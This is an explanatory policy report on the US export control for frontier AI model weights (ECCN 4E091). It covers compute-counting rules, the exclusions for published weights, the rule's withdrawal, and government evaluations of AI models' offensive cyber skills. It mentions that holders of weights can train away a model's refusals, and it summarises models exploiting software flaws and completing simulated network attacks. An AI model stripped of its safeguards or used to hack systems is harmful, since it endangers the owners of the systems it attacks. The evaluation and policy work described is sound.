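# The US export classification for AI model weights (ECCN 4E091), its withdrawal, and controls on cyber-capable models

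## What export classifications do and why model weights received one

ECCN 4E091 was an entry on the list of items whose export the United States controls. It covered the weights of the most advanced artificial intelligence models, which are the numerical values a model learns in training and needs to run. The entry came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items, which have both commercial and military applications. Most of the rule dealt with computer chips, which BIS had restricted since 2022. Weights were new to the list, and adding them meant applying terms like "shipment" and "destination" to a computer file.

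### How the licensing system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs its controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and an exporter first asks whether an item is "subject to the EAR". *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers almost anything in the United States and US-origin items wherever they are. It also covers foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and some items that foreign producers make with US technology or equipment (under a foreign direct product rule). Published information and software are generally excluded, which mattered a good deal for AI models. If an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter must then check the rest of the regulations to see whether it needs a licence.

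The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. According to a BIS booklet for exporters, the first digit gives one of ten categories and the letter after it gives one of five product groups. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Software has its own letter, D, so BIS was treating weights as know-how rather than as a program. Anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that no entry describes is classified as EAR99. Exporters can get a classification from the manufacturer, work it out themselves or ask BIS for an official answer.

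Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on four questions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019): what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An ECCN covers only the first. For the second, the exporter checks the ECCN against a country chart, and for the others, the exporter checks lists of restricted parties and prohibited end uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) warns that even low-technology consumer goods may need a licence if they are bound for an embargoed country, a buyer of concern or a prohibited use. An item that loses its entry on the list therefore remains subject to the regulations. Unless another entry describes it, it is classified as EAR99, and the controls on recipients and uses still apply.

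Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all trigger these requirements. BIS defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. If a company in California trains a model and copies the weights to a server in Ireland, it has exported them. Sending that copy from Ireland to Brazil is a reexport. Giving it to a different user within Ireland is an in-country transfer, which means any change of end user or end use inside one foreign country.

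The company can also export without sending anything abroad. If it releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, BIS treats the release as a deemed export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Letting someone inspect an item closely enough to learn the technology counts as a release. The E in 4E091 marks the weights as technology, and deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form in which software usually ships. If BIS had classified weights as object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would have raised no deemed-export issue.

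Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody has intentionally stored it in a country under a US arms embargo. This rule probably helps more with backups than with running a model abroad, since a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them.

When an export requires a licence, the exporter may still be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying if stated conditions are met. The AI Diffusion Rule contained one for model weights. According to the regulatory text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, the exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other listed allied destinations. For copies kept outside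 those destinations, it required storage in a facility that met specified security guidelines, and it excluded Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China.

If no licence exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows why it should be granted. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants it unless there is a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review presumes neither outcome. Changing the review policy can loosen a control considerably while the item stays on the list. In January 2026, for example, the administration moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters who met security and other conditions, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

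### What model weights are

An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations. Developers call the design and arrangement of those operations the architecture. A very small piece of one might compute

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights that make each input count for more or less, and b is a constant called a bias. A large language model chains together an enormous number of such steps. Before training, the w's and b's have arbitrary values, and the output is meaningless however good the architecture may be.

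Training sets the values of a model's weights. The developer feeds data into the model, and an optimisation algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the outputs become useful. In 4E091, BIS called the learned values "parameters" and defined the term as any value learned during training, so the entry covered biases as well as weights in the narrow sense.

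This process makes a stolen copy of the weights worth more than the rest of the model. Developers often document their architectures publicly, and a competitor can reverse engineer much of what they leave out. But the weights of an advanced model come only from running vast quantities of data through thousands of advanced chips for several months or more. Without the weights, stolen code produces meaningless output, and the thief still needs the chips to train the model. Stealing the weights avoids that expense, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

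Most people who use advanced models never hold the weights. They type into an application or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back an answer while the weights stay where they are. The developer can watch for misuse, add a filter or close an account, but can do none of this to someone with a private copy. BIS based its rule on this difference. The controls depended on the physical location of the weights, and BIS added no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs, which it saw as a way for users around the world to benefit from models while the weights stayed secure.

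The EAR's general definitions appear to support that line, since a chatbot's reply sends output across the border but not the parameters. The line was later contested. After the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in June 2026 on two models that customers reached online, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) raised the question of the legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export.

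### The government's case for control

In the preamble to the rule, BIS first argued for controlling weights on the grounds that access to them makes a model's safeguards easier to remove. Developers of advanced models typically build in protections so that a chatbot will refuse, for example, to help with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. Someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and can run it without any monitoring the developer applies to the public service.

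BIS also argued that even a single leak would be close to irreversible, because anyone can store, copy and send weights with basic computer equipment. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation obtaining the weights of an advanced model, which could give the group permanent access to everything the model could do. Chinese companies had reportedly bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, but those chips could not be copied as weights can. BIS therefore required a licence for every destination, rather than just for China and a few others. In its view, even a vetted company in an allied country carried some risk of theft.

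As for what an adversary might do with the weights, BIS relied largely on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had assessed in February 2024 that AI models could

- enable advanced military and intelligence applications;
- help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction;
- support powerful offensive cyber operations;
- assist human rights violations, such as mass surveillance.

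BIS cited the cyber risk again when it explained why the control should reach models trained abroad, saying that direct access to weights might let malicious actors build AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks. But it devoted more of its explanation to chemical and biological weapons. In defining 4E091, BIS used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for general capability and included no measure of a model's ability to hack.

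Nobody seriously disputes that model weights are easy to copy, but the claim about their danger was partly a forecast. BIS wrote that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities" and that the next generation would significantly lower the barriers to threatening activities. It based this on agreement among government experts rather than on test results. Licence requirements also constrain only people who intend to comply with them, so they would not stop a hacker from copying weights from a server in California. The rule could reduce theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of copies abroad and attaching security conditions to some of them, and it did much less to protect copies that never left the United States.

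BIS acknowledged that control also had drawbacks. It expected advanced models to bring benefits in health care, education and climate research, and it noted that US developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs that controls focus on core technologies that could pose a serious national security threat, and it treats US technological leadership as a security interest in itself. These considerations help explain why BIS paired a worldwide licence requirement with an exception for allies and excluded published models.

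### From chip controls to weights

The control on weights followed a series of controls on hardware. In October 2022, BIS required licences to send certain advanced chips, and equipment for making them, to China. It wanted to keep the Chinese military and intelligence services from using AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and surveillance. A year later it extended the chip controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the period as one of progressive expansion, "albeit in fits and starts".

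All of these measures restricted the means of making a model, but a country unable to buy the chips might still acquire a trained model. The 2025 rule covered both chips and weights, and each control depended on the other. Withholding weights achieves little against a rival who can train an equivalent model, which is why BIS stressed that countries of concern could not produce their own weights without thousands of advanced chips.

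BIS took other elements of the rule from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It quoted the order's definition of model weights. The order also required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including on how they protected the weights. Once a developer had reported, it could send the model abroad without permission. BIS used the same threshold in 4E091 but attached a licence requirement to it. It justified the threshold on export-control grounds, saying that restricting models below it would be ineffective because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

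As part of its broader rationale, BIS cited the national security memorandum on AI that Biden issued on 24 October 2024. The memorandum warned that misuse of AI could threaten national security and bolster authoritarianism, and that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" where systems lacked sufficient protections. BIS issued the rule less than three months later, in the administration's final days.

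The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and required compliance from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the new administration announced the rule's withdrawal in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

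## How to count training operations against the threshold

To decide whether ECCN 4E091 covered a model, a developer first had to count the operations used to train it. The entry applied to the "parameters" of an AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Elsewhere in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the threshold as "more than 10^26", which would exclude a model at exactly that figure. The entry is the binding text, and no real training run is likely to use exactly 10^26 operations, so the discrepancy has little practical effect compared with the choice of which operations to count.

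### What counts as a training operation

BIS defined "operations" as the mathematical operations used for pre-training and any subsequent training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Later stages include fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Collecting and curating the training data did not count, and neither did running the finished model for users. BIS did not mention failed experiments, but its definition concerned the training of the model being classified, so a developer could probably leave out a run that contributed nothing to the final weights.

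Developers were to count the operations required for every step of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This wording suggests counting the operations that the model's mathematics requires, rather than all those the hardware performs. For example, some training software computes the same intermediate results twice to save memory, and the repeats arguably fall outside the count. BIS also made no adjustment for numerical precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, the same as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, though it takes less computing work.

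To show how the count works, BIS took a very simple model: a single layer in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, so that the layer has N = I × O weights. For every training example, the computer first runs the model forwards to get an output. This takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N for each example, and for a data set of D examples it is

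operations = 6 × N × D

In a language model, N is the number of parameters used to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation in a modern model, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows as passages get longer. A developer whose estimate was 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, would need a fuller count.

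### Working the sum

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure in its list of large models. Training a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed the threshold, even though Llama was trained on more text.

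The formula needs more care with a mixture-of-experts model. Developers divide such a model into many sub-networks, or experts, and only a few of them work on any one token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters in total but uses 100 billion for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the sum is

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

With all 2 trillion parameters, the count would be 2.4 × 10^26. The two answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold. BIS's example covers only a layer that uses every weight, but its definition covers the operations required for training, and an idle expert requires none. The lower figure therefore appears to be right. At 100 billion active parameters, a developer would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A company could build a very large model of this kind and remain far below the threshold.

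A developer can also work from the hardware. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

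At 30 percent utilisation, the same cluster would take about 39 days. This method is useful to outsiders, who may know how many chips a company has and how long it trained but not how large the model is. But it is less exact, because the utilisation and the share of the cluster used for the run are usually guesses.

### Synthetic data, distillation and other doubtful cases

Many developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If only the operations used to train a model directly were counted, a company could use 10^26 operations to train one model, have it write the training data for a smaller one, and count very few operations for the smaller one.

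BIS's rule for synthetic data applied when more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single data-generation model. The developer then had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the data-generation model's weights were also unpublished, the operations spent training that model. Saved versions and fine-tuned variants of the same data-generation model counted as one model.

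Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and 20 percent of the training uses unpublished text from an in-house model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token. If the in-house model has 400 billion active parameters and wrote 4 trillion tokens, generating the data took another 3 × 10^24 operations or so. The total is about 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the new model over the threshold. If the synthetic text had made up 9 percent of the training instead, the count would have stayed at 3 × 10^25. The rule also added these operations only for unpublished data, so a developer that published its synthetic text would apparently have had nothing to add.

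Two further provisions limited the total. When several unpublished models supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest. The developer also counted each operation only once, so if model A helped to train models B and C, and both helped to train model D, A's operations were added to D's total once.

BIS did not mention distillation by name. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". If the student trains on the teacher's written answers, those answers are synthetic data and the ten percent rule plainly applies. But a developer can also train the student on ordinary published text, to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. It is less clear whether those probabilities are data the teacher "generated", though treating them that way would fit the rule's purpose.

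Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades these attempts (known as rollouts), and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The adjustments are obviously training. The rollouts are closer to ordinary use of the model, and they can take more computation than the adjustments if the developer discards most of them. One reading is that producing rollouts is a step in the "subsequent training process", so all the operations used to produce them count. Another is that rollouts are synthetic data from an earlier version of the same model, so those operations count only if training on the rollouts exceeds the ten percent share.

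The choice of reading could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 6 × 10^24 for reinforcement-learning adjustments and 1.2 × 10^25 to generate attempts. On the first reading, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. On the second, the attempts don't count and the adjustments make up about six percent of training, so the total is 9.6 × 10^25, which is below it. As developers use more computation for reinforcement learning, the choice would affect more models.

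BIS set no rule for counting merged models, which a developer makes by averaging the weights of two or more existing models. Merging takes almost no computation, so counting only the merging would be meaningless. The cautious approach would be to add up the training behind every model in the merger, counting any shared training once. Two models built from the same 6 × 10^25 base, each with 1 × 10^25 of further training, would then total 8 × 10^25 rather than 1.4 × 10^26. A company could object that neither model was trained on the other's output and that the entry did not require adding their training together. The rule left such questions open, but exporters could put them to BIS in a classification request.

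### How many models had crossed the line

Developers can do this arithmetic from their own records, but outsiders often cannot, because companies seldom publish a closed model's size or the amount of data used to train it. When those details are missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores, since the two tend to rise together. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. An error of that size matters near a threshold. For example, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, and an error of up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction would put the true figure between about 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26.

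Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch rates the Grok-3 estimate as high-precision but labels the Opus 4 estimate speculative, with a likely range that starts at half the threshold. Epoch gave no figure for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, outsiders could therefore confidently name only one model above the threshold.

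For 2026, the best public figures are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from trends in spending, chip performance and the number of models released each year to project about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure ranges from about 10 with slower investment to about 80 with faster investment. Spending has kept up since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, although those figures include spending on serving customers as well as training. The number of models above the threshold by late 2026 was probably in the tens.

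The number of controlled items would have been larger still. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because R1 builds on V3. BIS controlled parameters, and every fine-tuned version of a model has its own. Epoch also projected more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030, and warned that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to handle that many models or raise the threshold over time.

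### Whether training compute predicts cyber skill

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the size of its data set and the compute used to train it. It said there was a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". It acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear and promised to consider them.

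The qualification about architecture matters because architectures and training methods keep changing, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Since BIS issued the rule, researchers have also learned a lot about the use of models in cyberattacks, one of the harms BIS was concerned about.

#### The strongest models

Some of the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. In its narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, at difficulty levels from technical non-expert to expert. In its "cyber ranges", a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

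In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73 percent success rate on expert tasks that no model could complete a year earlier. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version, tested by AISI a month later, finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no earlier model had finished. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,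 so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected networks.

This pattern is broadly what BIS would have expected. The companies that spend the most on training tend to produce the models that are best at hacking, and no small model has come close to Mythos on a full attack. But AISI ranks models by name and release date rather than by training compute, so its results support the proxy only indirectly. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, Mythos Preview came out around seven months ahead of the trend. A jump of that size is hard to foresee from training compute, which grows fairly steadily.

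Cheaper models have not stayed behind for long. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and did worse on the range. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI similarly put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

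AISI also found that a long attempt at the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of using a model doesn't measure how much compute went into training it, and the Chinese developers may have caught up partly by using more compute themselves. Either way, a threshold that captures only the most dangerous hacking models one year will also capture models with fairly ordinary skills a year or two later.

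#### Computing power at the time of use

A bigger problem with the proxy is that a model's cyber skill depends on how much computation it uses while working on a task, and none of that counts towards 10^26. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model may process. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised their limits far above the usual level. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10, which almost any attacker could afford.

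AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length 80 percent of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a similar finding by Lyptus Research. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers allowed it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

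In each case the weights stayed the same, and so did the count of training operations. A licensing officer looking only at that count would have seen no difference between a model that could manage two hours of expert work and one that could manage fourteen. But AISI found that newer models gained much more from a larger budget than older ones did, which suggests that the ability to use extra computation comes largely from training. AISI could not say precisely how much of this was due to the model and how much to the software around it.

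#### Small models and good tools

If a small model could do what Mythos did, a threshold on training compute would do little against hackers. Stanislav Fort, of the security company AISLE, set out to test whether small models could do it within days of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE runs its own vulnerability-finding system and works with many different models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model, but it did publish its transcripts.

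In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small or cheap models with some context. All eight models he tried found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model with 5.1 billion active parameters worked out the full chain of reasoning, while another model declared the code sound.

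These results are weaker than they seem. Giving a model the right function removes the hardest part of the search, since an operating system contains an enormous amount of code and almost all of it is harmless. After a reader raised the issue, Fort also gave six of the models the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time. Three reported a vulnerability in every run, so their detection of the real bug is little evidence that they can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

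The small models also fell short at building an attack. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send about 304 bytes at a time, but the attack Mythos wrote needed more than 1,000, so Mythos split it across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, although several suggested other plausible but untested approaches. Fort said that his experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

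Other tests have come closer to realistic conditions. AISLE later used an automated scanner to run six models on both vulnerable and corrected code, and its *System Over Model* describes some very small ones as surprisingly good at the task. The company Vidoc Security gave two publicly available models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, an open-source coding agent and tested them on Anthropic's examples. The Decoder treated that study and Fort's as evidence against the idea that only Mythos could do such work, though neither study disputed Mythos's overall strength. The models in the Vidoc study were far from small, so it is better evidence that tools are valuable than that training compute is irrelevant.

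Specialised training can also make up for size on some tasks. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites work by IBM Research on a family of security models with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. The largest model ranked first and the smallest second at matching reported vulnerabilities to the underlying type of weakness. This is mainly a defensive task, and very different from breaking into a network.

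*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a 2025 paper, provides the closest thing to a direct test of size. It combined five cyber benchmarks and found that OpenAI's lightweight o4-mini outperformed both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI believes that o4-mini took fewer than 10^25 operations to train and that the two larger models took more. If those estimates are right, the model trained with the least compute performed best of the three. However, the margin was small, and the best models at the time could manage only tasks that take a human about six minutes. OpenAI may also have trained o4-mini on a larger model's output, in which case the rule on synthetic data might have raised its count considerably.

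#### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of a compute threshold can accept nearly all of this and still want one. Developers set a compute budget at the start of training, as BIS pointed out, so a company knows months in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold and can prepare its security and its licence application. A cyber test can't be run until the model exists, and by then somebody may already have copied the weights to a server abroad.

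The AISI results also show that the alternative, testing capabilities, is unsettled. If the same model has a horizon of 2 hours or 14 depending on the token limit, a regulator would have to fix the limit before a score could be meaningful. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By May 2026, according to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest of its narrow tasks, even with the smaller token budget, so those tasks could no longer measure how capable the models were. Counting operations is ambiguous too, for example in how to treat reinforcement learning, but two engineers with the same records should arrive at nearly the same number. The count also covers dangers that nobody has yet designed a test for.

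These are good reasons to use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but weaker reasons to let it decide which models to control, as it very nearly did in 4E091. Apart from some allowances tied to published models, BIS provided no second stage in which a developer could show that a model above 10^26 operations was harmless, or the government could add a smaller model that was harmful. A large model with no hacking ability would have been on the control list, while a specialised hacking model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have stayed off it, even when connected to good tools and given a large token budget.

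## How published weights took a model out of the control

A model that took more than 10^26 operations to train could still fall outside ECCN 4E091 because of two notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security attached to the entry. Note 1 excluded "published" weights, meaning those a developer had made available to the public, and models built on them with a limited amount of further training. Note 2 excluded closed models that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best published model.

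### What counted as published

BIS took its definition of "published" from section 734.7(a) of the EAR, which covers technology and software of all kinds. Technology or software is published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library or an open website. The EAR generally do not apply to published technology, so for weights that were already published, Note 1 only confirmed an existing rule.

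In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the full weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Its licence lets anyone download, modify and fine-tune the model. If a US company had done the same under 4E091, it would have needed no export licence, even though people in China or Iran could have downloaded the weights.

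Under Note 1, only the weights had to be public. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, but that would have made no difference under Note 1. Weights available only to approved researchers are clearly not public. It is harder to classify weights that anyone can download under a licence that limits further copying, because that limit might mean they don't count as published.

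The weights of a large model were controlled until they were published. A US developer would ordinarily have needed a licence to send a copy to one customer in Brazil, but could have put the file online for everybody without one. BIS was presumably relying on commercial interest to keep developers from often getting around the rule this way, since a company that gives its weights away can no longer charge for exclusive access to them.

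### The fine-tuning allowance

Note 1 also excluded models derived from published weights, up to a limit on the additional training. People who download an open model often train it further, and many keep the result private. Without this exclusion, a hospital that adapted a very large open model to medical records could have ended up with a controlled item.

BIS gave two figures for the limit. In the preamble, it was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. In the list entry, the fixed amount was 2.5 × 10^25. The second figure is correct, because the list entry is the regulation and the preamble only explains it. It also fits the rest of the rule better, because it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. The law firm ArentFox Schiff used the same figure in *The Parting Blow*.

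The Note 2 figure is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. Suppose that it is 4 × 10^25:

25% × (4 × 10^25) = 1 × 10^25

If a company further trains a published model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, the fixed amount is the larger of the two limits, so the allowance is 2.5 × 10^25. If the company adds 2.3 × 10^25 operations, the total of 1.03 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but Note 1 excludes the new model. If it adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the exclusion no longer applies, so the new weights need a licence. Under the preamble's figure, even 2.3 × 10^25 would have exceeded the allowance.

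Now suppose that the Note 2 figure is 2 × 10^26:

25% × (2 × 10^26) = 5 × 10^25

For a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the allowance doubles to 5 × 10^25, which is more than the fixed amount. A company could add 4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10^26, and the resulting model would be free of the control. If the company added 6 × 10^25, the control would apply.

A model that went over the allowance was controlled only if its total training compute reached 10^26 operations. Adding 3 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would give about 6.8 × 10^25, which the entry did not cover. Note 2 could also exempt a model above 10^26. If the company in the second example had added 6 × 10^25 operations to a smaller published model of 1.2 × 10^26, the total of 1.8 × 10^26 would have been below the Note 2 figure.

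BIS described the allowance as covering a "relatively small amount" of extra training. It was small relative to the threshold, but even the minimum allowance was roughly two-thirds of the 3.8 × 10^25 or so operations Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, from scratch. A developer could have used all of it to teach a published model to break into computer networks, kept the new weights private and sent them abroad without a licence under 4E091. The controls on prohibited recipients and uses would still have applied.

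BIS did not define "derived". A fine-tuned copy is clearly derived from the original, but a new model trained from scratch on an open model's answers may not be. A company could apparently also have restarted the count by publishing an intermediate version, since anything built on that version would again derive from published weights. But the company would have had to give away most of its work, so few would have wanted to.

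### A floor that was meant to rise

Note 2 dealt with closed models that had no published ancestor. Applying it meant identifying the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard tests of model performance), and estimating how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

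The estimate could differ from the number of operations the open model's developer had used. If a company used 4 × 10^26 operations to train an open model that others could match with 1.5 × 10^26, the Note 2 figure was 1.5 × 10^26.

Because the entry started at 10^26 operations, a lower Note 2 figure had no effect on closed models. The two together worked like this:

effective threshold = the higher of 10^26 and the Note 2 figure

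The fine-tuning allowance was always a quarter of the effective threshold, so publishing a strong open model could both free some closed models from the control and let people fine-tune open models for longer before the control applied to them.

Suppose a company holds a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the Note 2 figure is 4 × 10^25, so the model is subject to the control. A year later, a rival publishes a model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, and the closed model no longer needs a licence. ArentFox Schiff described this as letting the scale "float upwards" as developers published better models.

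BIS also wanted to stop the figure from falling, so it wrote that it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". After another year of better training methods, it might take only 1.2 × 10^26 operations to match the same open model. If the figure fell too, the closed model would come back under control even though it had not changed.

This protected exporters from reversals, but the figure could still lag behind the capabilities of open models. If the next open model were more capable but took only 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train, the figure would stay at 2 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 2.2 × 10^26 operations would remain controlled even if the new open model outperformed it.

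### Who decided

An exporter could classify its own model only by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) and the Department of Energy. It could instead ask BIS to classify the model, which would have been the only option if the government had published nothing relevant.

There were good reasons not to leave the estimate entirely to companies, since an exporter often can't find out how much computation went into someone else's model and would benefit from a high estimate. But this meant companies had to wait for an official view of a market in which new models appear every few weeks. ArentFox Schiff predicted that comparing a closed model with an open one would be difficult, and suggested submitting a classification request instead.

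Choosing the benchmarks would also have been difficult. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. BIS would have had to replace tests as models became too capable for them, while keeping the Note 2 figure from falling, and new tests could have changed which open model counted as the most advanced.

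### Fewer operations or less power

In the preamble, BIS said it would not require a licence for closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open one. The test in Note 2 is based on the number of training operations. The two tests produce the same result as long as more computation means more capability, but they can produce opposite results when a developer trains an open model very efficiently.

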